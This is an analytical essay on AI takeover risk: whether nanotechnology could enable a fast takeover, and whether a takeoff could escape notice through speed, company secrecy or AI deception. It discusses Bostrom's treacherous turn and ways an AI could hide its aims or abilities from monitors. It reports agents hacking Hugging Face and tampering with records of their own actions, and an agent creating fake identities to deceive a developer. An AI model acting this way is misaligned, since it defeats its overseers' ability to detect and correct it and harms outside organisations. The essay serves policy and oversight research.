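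*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the four letters in which the two men argued about this. In the first, Drexler complained that Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. Drexler's assemblers would position reactive molecules, not individual atoms. They would need no fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in living cells, need none.

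Smalley welcomed Drexler's agreement that fingers wouldn't work, and asked what an assembler would use instead. If it used enzymes, he argued, something would have to make them, replace damaged ones and correct their mistakes. The assembler would also have to work in water, so it couldn't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials that modern technology depends on. If it didn't use water, it would need chemistry that nobody had discovered.

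Drexler replied that his factory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors would carry molecules to machines that pressed them together, and keeping the molecules apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. The atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machines would not have to hold each atom individually. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or build something else.

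In the last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make two people fall in love by pushing them together. Pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one, because all their atoms have to move in the right way. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was likely to be "very, very short". To get more control, an assembler would need something like an enzyme, and therefore a liquid.

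Drexler was right that his design had never included the fingers Smalley objected to. Smalley's point about the number of usable reactions was much stronger. An engineer can work around a failed reaction only if there are enough alternatives, and Drexler didn't show that there would be. Theory alone couldn't settle the question, and chemists had done very few of the experiments that might.

Drexler ended his first letter with Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. More than twenty years later, assemblers do seem to be taking longer than their proponents expected, but nobody knows whether they are possible.

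### Factories instead of free replicators

The factory in Drexler's letters came from his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). It would weigh about a kilogram, fit on a desk and turn a solution of small organic molecules into a kilogram of products every hour. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would have ten stages. The smallest machines would join molecules into tiny blocks, larger machines would join the blocks into bigger ones, and so on up to a finished object about 20 centimetres across.

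Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, regretted that he hadn't described such factories from the start. Readers of his first book had become fixated on "grey goo", his name for self-copying machines that spread out of control. He would rather people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He argued that factories would be simpler and more efficient than free-floating replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a replicator that could run wild.

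This is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about a takeover. Drexler acknowledges that the laws of physics allow runaway replication, and a hostile AI might have a reason to build a replicator even if no company did. Factories could also multiply very quickly. If a one-kilogram factory could make all of its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour, so the factories could weigh a ton in total after ten hours and a million tons after thirty.

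By then the factories would be making a million tons of products an hour, about five times as much as the world's steel industry. They would need a similar weight of refined chemicals every hour, and no existing supply chain could deliver that. An AI would have to keep building mines, pipes and power plants to supply its factories, and these might take much longer to double than the factories.

### The National Research Council's assessment

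Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and chapter 5 of the US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) was close to one. Congress had asked about self-assembly, in which molecules form structures without anything positioning them. The committee decided to consider manufacturing with molecular precision as well.

It found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, but had no way to correct errors. Each extra part adds another chance of a mistake, so almost every product with enough parts would be defective. Complex products would need something more like Drexler's controlled manufacturing. To make large objects cheaply, that process would have to be very fast and accurate and waste almost no energy.

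The committee said the arguments for this used accepted science but lacked experiments to support many of the main ideas. It didn't call this impossible, but said the speed, error rates, efficiency and range of reactions that such systems might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted", so it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

Its most important point for the AI argument was that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but not how to build it. Drexler's machines required tools that didn't exist, and building those tools might require others that didn't exist either.

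The committee compared this work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published the theory of space rockets in 1903. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* makes the same comparison in discussing the common criticism that experimenters have made very little progress since 1992. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, so a delay of a few decades doesn't show that a theory is wrong. But plenty of visionary designs never get built, and we remember Tsiolkovsky partly because people eventually built space rockets.

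### What laboratories can do in 2026

Researchers at IBM first moved individual atoms into a chosen pattern in 1989, using a scanning tunnelling microscope. The atoms in early experiments like this were only weakly attached to the surface. An assembler would have to make strong chemical bonds, which is much harder.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, now does this on a very small scale. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes an earlier experiment. The researchers scattered tall molecules across a flat silicon surface to serve as tools, and used the microscope's tip as the workpiece. They lined up one molecule with a particular hydrogen atom on the tip and brought them together until the molecule pulled the atom off.

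The company has since started adding atoms as well. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites and joined them, step by step, into short chains. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported adding carbon to a clean silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it.

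In these experiments, researchers chose where bonds would form without using an enzyme or a liquid, which answers part of Smalley's objection. But they have demonstrated only a few such reactions so far, and the products are simple structures on a surface. None of them is a machine, let alone one that can build another machine.

The conditions were also far from those of a desktop factory. In *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, Blue and colleagues describe working at 4 kelvin, or about −269 °C, with custom-made molecules. Atoms vibrate much more at room temperature, which makes them harder to position. Speed is an even bigger problem. A microscope that placed one atom a minute would take about 1,900 years to build Drexler's billion-atom replicator, which is supposed to copy itself in 17 minutes.

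The work has been slow as well. A member of the CBN team wrote in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that the team's first academic paper on experiments with these tools had only just come out, though the work went back to the 2010s. The company had been filing patents instead of publishing, so outsiders may have underestimated its progress. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, a newsletter article, Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the main papers and bring more than two decades of theoretical work to the project.

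Physics World (2026) reports that an international team used electron beams to move columns of atoms inside a crystal, creating structures not found in nature. The technique could be useful for quantum devices, but it rearranges atoms already in the crystal rather than building new objects from raw materials.

Protein design is much further along. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins on computers, and laboratories can now make proteins unlike any in nature. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an unsigned digest and so a weak source, mentions a new company selling small designed proteins that act on cell receptors, as well as better methods for folding DNA into chosen shapes. These molecules can bind to a target or form a structure, but nobody has used them to make a general-purpose assembler.

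### Yudkowsky's shortcut through biology

Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that an AI could skip most of this slow progress by starting with biology. It would first learn enough about protein folding to design new proteins for particular jobs. Commercial laboratories and a human helper would then produce the proteins without needing to understand them. The proteins would form a crude molecular machine that could follow instructions, and the AI would use it to build successively better machines until it had full molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky could imagine this taking about a week.

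The suggestion has the great advantage of using existing machinery. Cells build complicated molecules from digital instructions, and companies will make DNA to order. Drexler also proposed starting with simple molecular machines in a liquid and using them to build more precise ones, though he expected this to take a large, coordinated engineering effort.

Part of the first step happened in 2020, when AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, could predict the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Biologists gained an extremely useful tool, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed in the six years since.

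This suggests that protein folding was only one of many obstacles, though it isn't a fair test of the whole scenario, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and couldn't plan the later steps. You can't tell from a protein's shape how fast it works, what else it will stick to or whether it will fit together with fifty other new proteins. Getting from soft proteins in water to the stiff, dry machines in *Nanosystems* would be harder still.

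### Whether an AI could design it by thought alone

A superintelligent AI would know far more chemistry than any person and could simulate millions of designs. The laws of quantum mechanics that govern chemical bonds are well known, so it may not need to discover new physics. This is the best reason to think it could do most of the work on a computer.

But computers can solve the equations exactly only for very small systems. For anything as big as an assembler, they have to use approximations, and small errors add up. If a design depended on 100 independent predictions, each 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all were right would be only 37 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be less than 1 per cent.

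Experiments let a designer find and correct these errors one at a time, but they can take much longer than the thinking. Suppose an AI needed 100 rounds of experiments, each lasting three days and depending on the results of the one before. Even if it thought instantly, it would need 300 days. Running more experiments in parallel would help only if some rounds turned out not to depend on the results of the one before.

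Greater intelligence could still reduce the number of rounds. People often run experiments that teach them very little, or miss what their results mean. An AI that learned ten times as much from each round might finish in a month. Nobody knows how many rounds it would need, and that number affects the speed of this step more than how fast the AI can think.

The AI would also need instruments. Very few laboratories can do what CBN does, and they rely on human suppliers for equipment and custom-made molecules. An AI could design better instruments, but people would have to build them, at least until it had robots or molecular machines of its own. Chan and colleagues include scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades, but they also warn that experiments and supply chains would still take time.

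A takeover that depends on nanotechnology could therefore take much longer than the AI's rise in intelligence. If an AI became superintelligent in a day and then needed a year of laboratory work, it would spend that year in the third of Bostrom's four phases, when it has to prepare in secret. In Yudkowsky's version, the same phase could last about a week.

### Getting by without nanotechnology

An AI could use nanotechnology both to overcome its opponents and to replace human industry afterwards. Other technologies might do only one of these.

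Hacking is the most obvious substitute for the first job, because it needs no new science. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues think a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But they expect that defenders might keep up by using AI to find and fix weaknesses just as quickly. A government might have no such defense against nanotechnology if it lacked comparable machines.

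Even an AI that hacked every computer in the world would control only machines that already exist. It could shut down a power station remotely, but it couldn't replace a broken turbine. Hacking might therefore let it threaten everyone while it still depended on people to keep those machines running.

Robots could eventually replace those people, though probably not within hours. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* discusses large self-copying factories that would need skilled remote operators for 2 to 20 years while they grew. If an AI started with a million robots capable of human work, it would need 13 doublings to have about as many robots as there are people. That would take 13 years at one doubling a year, or just over three years at one every three months. Either doubling time would be very short by the standards of ordinary industry, but far longer than Drexler's 17 minutes.

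The AI could also keep using people. If it controlled a government, or if a small group ruled through it, workers could run the mines and power stations for wages or out of fear. The singleton would be less secure because its workers could strike or sabotage it, but human rulers have always had this problem. Meanwhile, the AI could gradually build robots. This route requires the political and military success that the earlier steps of the argument are meant to explain, but no breakthrough in manufacturing.

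Nanotechnology is only one of several technologies that could make whoever had them more dangerous, and Forethought lists it alongside others such as drone swarms. If assemblers were proved impossible, a takeover by hacking, persuasion, robots or ordinary armies would still be possible. The proof would mainly rule out the most extreme version, in which an AI with no human allies replaces the world's industry within days.

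Yudkowsky also thought an AI might find some infrastructure other than nanotechnology that it could build just as fast. We can't rule that out, since people in 1900 couldn't have listed the technologies of 2000. But a technology nobody has thought of has no known doubling time, so it gives us no reason to prefer an estimate of a week to one of ten years.

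## Whether a takeoff could finish before others notice

Bostrom wrote of a fast takeoff in *Superintelligence* that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." An AI that could win in a day might not need to hide at all, whereas one that needed a year of laboratory work before it could overpower anyone would have to avoid suspicion for that whole year.

He expected that news of a takeoff lasting decades would get out, but that insiders might keep one lasting months or years secret. Governments might also watch promising projects and seize one that seemed close to success.

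Secrecy helps a singleton form only if the project surprises whoever could have stopped it. Even if the public knew nothing about the project, several governments could be following it closely, and they could still sabotage it or take it over. A project could surprise everyone able to stop it in three ways.

| What hides the takeoff | Who would have to miss it | What they would have to miss |
|---|---|---|
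| Speed | Everyone, including the developer's staff, for hours or days | A sudden jump in what the AI can do |
| Secrecy by the developer | Governments and rival companies, for months or years | How good the developer's best models are and how much research they do |
| Concealment by the AI | The developer's staff, until the AI is too strong to stop | The AI's real abilities or aims |

A company's secrecy and an AI's deception can occur together. If a company told outsiders nothing about its best AI, the AI would only have to deceive the company's own staff to go unnoticed.

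### Too fast to stop

A fast takeoff could finish before anyone stopped it, even if people were watching carefully. Suppose one began at ten on a Friday night and lasted twelve hours. An engineer might see the first odd result at midnight, spend three hours ruling out a bug, and need until breakfast to reach someone with the authority to shut down a system worth billions of dollars. If that person then wanted a second opinion, the takeoff could be over before anyone acted.

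OpenAI warned of a similar danger in its 2023 safety framework, writing that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*).

In the economists' models, though, software efficiency starts doubling every day only after progress has been accelerating for years, so people would have plenty of time to notice something unusual even if the last stage took a day. Some companies are already talking openly about recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors he expected this to speed up progress over the following year.

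Bostrom's sentence is literally true only of a takeoff that starts with a sudden jump. In a weaker, more plausible version, everyone knows that AI is improving quickly but nobody recognises the decisive stage when it arrives. Frequent warnings could make this more likely, because if a new report of faster progress appears every month, the report of the decisive stage may look like all the others.

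### What outsiders could see

A takeoff that lasted months would give outsiders more time to find evidence, but each kind of evidence has a weakness.

| Sign | Who might see it | Why it might not reveal a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power use | Satellite operators, electricity companies, neighbours | The buildings look much the same whether the chips serve customers or improve AI |
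| Chip purchases | Suppliers, rivals, customs officials | A software intelligence explosion could use chips the company already owns |
| Changes in staff | Recruiters, rivals, former colleagues | A company might stop hiring because of automation or because it is short of money |
| Leaks | Journalists, spies, governments | Fewer people might know the secret as AI takes over the research |
| Sudden new products | Customers and competitors | The company can keep its best model for itself |
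| Physical manufacture | Suppliers, regulators, satellite operators | It may come late, or the AI may win by hacking or persuasion instead |

The size of a leading AI project is very hard to hide because the project needs enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips from a few suppliers. Governments can therefore identify most of the organisations capable of a takeoff, but they can't use the same evidence to tell when a takeoff begins. A data centre might use the same 500 megawatts to run automated AI researchers as it did to answer customers' questions the day before.

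If a company moved chips from its customers to its AI researchers, customers might notice their service becoming slower or more expensive. But a company that was already adding chips could give all the new ones to its AI researchers without taking any from its customers.

The AI would leave much clearer physical signs if it had to build things. Molecular nanotechnology's first laboratory experiments might look like ordinary chemistry, but at large scale it would eventually need factories, mines and power plants, which would be hard to miss.

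### The Manhattan Project

The wartime programme to build the atomic bomb is the best-known attempt to keep a huge technical project secret. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. Most of the workers didn't know what they were helping to make. Harry Truman didn't learn the details until he became president in April 1945, and the public found out only when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

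The secret was also kept from Germany. After the war in Europe ended, the British detained ten German scientists at a house in England. Most had worked on nuclear research, and several at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him that they were probably working on a bomb. Spies at the Los Alamos laboratory, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, later passed on technical details. Stalin already knew about the new weapon when Truman hinted at it in July 1945.

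The Manhattan Project supports Bostrom's view that insiders might keep a moderate takeoff secret from the public, but it also suggests that a determined foreign government would probably find out. Soviet knowledge of the project didn't stop it, however. A rival that discovered an AI takeoff might be no better able to stop it, and might have far less time to catch up.

Flyorov's clue, that physicists had stopped publishing on fission, would be less useful today because leading AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves. Improving software also releases nothing like the radioactive debris that an American aircraft picked up within five days of the first Soviet bomb test, on 29 August 1949.

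Another difference is the number of people who know. Suppose 1,000 people know about a secret takeoff, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in any month. The chance that nobody leaks it for six months is only about 0.2 per cent. If 20 people know, the chance is about 89 per cent. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous AI to a handful of people. Automation could therefore remove most potential leakers just as the secret became important.

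### What companies use before they release it

A company can keep an AI secret by using it internally instead of selling it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a system still in development, an internally deployed system is already doing useful work.

Internal systems can be more dangerous than the public versions. Companies often do their own research with "helpful-only" models, which try to comply with any request. They may also let an internal system read secret code, change experimental code or start training runs. An internal system can improve gradually as staff train it on company data and connect it to other systems, so there may be no release at which anyone has to check it.

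METR's November report on Anthropic shows that a company can finish training a model months before the public learns of it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the first of the three unreleased models in July, at least three months before the report, and the last in September or October.

Even experts who followed the subject closely were surprised. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's best estimate implies a speedup of about 1.8.

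METR dated the acceleration of Anthropic's AI development to October 2025, about thirteen months before METR published its findings. Anthropic had released some information in between, but METR concluded that its public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Even without secrecy, others might be slow to notice a takeoff, because a change in pace takes time to measure. Suppose a company's test scores normally rise by 15 points a year and then start rising twice as fast. After one month they are only 1.25 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. After six months they are 7.5 points above it. Someone with access to every internal score might still need several months to be confident that progress had accelerated.

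### The treacherous turn

The developer might also fail to notice because the AI is deceiving it. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a future in which smarter machines keep proving safer. Driverless cars have fewer accidents, military robots hit fewer bystanders, and people who predicted disaster look foolish.

Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the outside world. Its behavior improves as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out. The AI cooperated while it was weak, but once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning and pursues its own goals, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

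A safe AI and a patient, dangerous one could both pass every test, so the value of testing depends heavily on whether a deceptive AI ever makes mistakes. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that their AI is dangerous. If a dangerous AI would never make a mistake, their estimate should still be 10 per cent after 300 successful tests. If it would give itself away in 1 per cent of tests, 300 successes should reduce their estimate to about 0.5 per cent.

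Bostrom adds that the AI need not have planned the turn from the beginning. He describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably. Earlier tests couldn't have revealed this plan, because the AI hadn't thought of it yet. An AI might also let its developers shut it down after an interesting malfunction, if this would lead them to trust a successor with the same goal.

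A deceptive AI would have to become good at deception before anybody caught it practising. So far, investigators have caught some fairly obvious attempts. Chan and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July tried to tamper with records of their own actions. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that an Anthropic agent created fake identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and tried to trick a real software developer.

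These cases show that a treacherous turn might give some warning, since early attempts at deception can fail. They don't show how many attempts succeed, because people can only report the deceptions they discover. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also note that the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

I think an AI could hide its aims more easily than a takeoff. Its aims might leave no trace until it acted on them, but for a takeoff it would have to use a lot of computing power and become much better at research, which its developer would be measuring constantly. It could hide some of its ability by deliberately performing badly, but then the developer might retrain or replace it. A takeoff would be easier to hide if people had already handed the measuring over to AI.

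### How long detection took in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 give a few real examples of how long people take to notice what their systems are doing.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, nine days after it began, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

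Another case took much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned about this in August, six to eleven weeks later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access.

Anthropic's delays may have been similar. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April.

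The next table compares the delays in the OpenAI cases, and the thirteen months before METR's report, with takeoffs of different lengths. It shows how much of each takeoff would be over by the time somebody noticed.

| Delay | Three-day takeoff | Six-month takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | All of it | 5% | 1% |
| 12 weeks | All of it | 46% | 12% |
| 13 months | All of it | All of it | 54% |

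The percentages refer to time, and most of the growth may come near the end. In the earlier model with an r of 1.5, software efficiency reaches about 1.3 times its starting level after 12 weeks and 4.6 times after 13 months, on the way to 1,000 times. Someone who noticed a year late would still have more than a year before progress was ten times faster.

The incidents are only indirect evidence about whether people would notice a takeoff. The attack on Hugging Face gave an outside company a strong reason to investigate. A takeoff inside a developer's own data centres might have no victim until the end, so it could go unnoticed for longer. But it might also involve months of activity, which would give people more time to notice than the three days the Hugging Face attack lasted.

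The volume of AI activity can also hide important incidents. About 1,200 agents took part in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that the outside investigators said they needed AI to analyse it. Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have done any real harm, but an important incident could be among them without anyone having read the record.

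Monitoring of AI systems might improve. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused some training in August while it added safety and monitoring measures, and paused training of its most advanced models again after finding more problems. Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta and co-wrote a warning about an intelligence explosion, thinks companies already need AI to monitor their agents because people can't keep up. Reliable AI monitors would reduce delays in noticing problems, but monitors that shared the agents' aims could make a treacherous turn easier.

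### What the law requires companies to report

Governments could shorten these delays by requiring companies to report on their internal systems. Kwon and Casper examined four laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or proposal | What authorities would learn about internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model depend on placing it on the market |
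| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | It doesn't define "extensive" internal use, and nobody independently checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same quarterly summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of large developers | It has the same gaps as SB 53 and no protection for whistleblowers |
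| US federal AIREA bill | Code, training data and models, if officials ask for them | The ban on unapproved deployment doesn't apply while a system stays inside the company |

Both state laws require a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News.

A takeoff could begin and end between two quarterly reports. If it lasted one month and was equally likely to start on any day, the chance of this would be two in three. Even if a report came due during the takeoff, the company would submit a summary of its own risk assessments, and officials would have no way to check it.

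A takeoff might also produce no incident to report. An AI that made research much faster, obeyed its instructions and harmed nobody would look like a commercial success. Kwon and Casper point out that governments learn from incident reports about failures but not about the normal operations that come before them.

The EU AI Act may cover more internal use than it seems to. Kwon and Casper think internal use usually counts as putting a system "into service", and that the exemption for scientific research wouldn't apply to a company using AI to develop commercial models. The Act also says that a model should count as on the market once its developer builds it into a system in service. That might trigger the detailed reports as well, but these boundaries are untested.

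A more basic problem with the federal bill is that officials would have to know a model existed before they could demand its code. If the company never released the model, they might have no reason to ask. An employee could tell them, and SB 53 protects some employees who do, but that person would have to recognise the danger and risk their career.

### Indicators of a takeoff

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Several of these measures could help someone recognise a takeoff.

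| Measure | A possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| How the company divides its computing power | Much more of it goes to running AI inside the company |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | The share rises as AI replaces staff |
| Number of human researchers | It falls while research speeds up |
| What AI may do without approval | AI can start important experiments or training runs on its own |
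| AI's role in major decisions | AI chooses research priorities and people hardly review its choices |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | AI sabotages experiments or hides its behaviour more often |

They suggest that governments could collect four of these measures confidentially, covering the use of computing power, research spending, major decisions and subversion. Outsiders could try to estimate staff numbers and the division of computing power from public information.

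No single measure would be enough. A company might spend more on chips because prices rose, or lose research staff to a competitor. The researchers therefore recommend looking at several measures together. If AI was making more of the important decisions and reviewers were also finding more faults in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

Companies don't yet publish enough information about AI's role in their research. The paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use or how much progress comes from AI's own ideas. It also found that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, but this doesn't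 rule out a secret one.

*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on 14 October, described a report that offered a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build self-improving AI. OpenAI has said that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside companies, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

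### Letting outsiders in

Reports from companies are easier to trust if someone else can check them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, and that the argument left out some ways AI research could accelerate. METR also noted that the section relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

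Also in May, METR published a broader report on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review private evidence. The companies had no editorial control, but they could decide what private evidence METR disclosed.

Chan and colleagues go further, suggesting that governments could require independent experts to evaluate AI systems before companies use them internally, or place experts inside companies to audit or supervise their research. The United States already bases inspectors at nuclear power plants, and Kwon and Casper point out that these inspectors can see monitoring data in real time.

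In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says this plan is separate from METR's eleven-week investigation. He thinks the investigation shows why evaluators are useful, because people with more access can form a clearer picture and are better placed to give a warning.

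An evaluator who works at a company every day might notice within days what METR took months to establish. But this helps outsiders only if the evaluator can tell them, and a public warning detailed enough for them to check might also help competitors. That risk was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report.

Confidential reports to governments might solve this problem. According to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, some people now want at least the US Congress to see METR's full report. Confidential reporting could keep the information from rival companies while letting public officials act on it. It could also help one government take over the project and hide it, so a takeoff that the US government knew about might still surprise the Chinese government.

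Officials would also need to decide in advance how to respond. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data centre operators prepare ways to pause particular AI research work. With a plan like this, an engineer who saw something strange at midnight could call someone already authorised to stop the work. The drawback would be occasional false alarms. A warning system that wrongly stopped a company's research on one day in every thousand would do so about once every three years.
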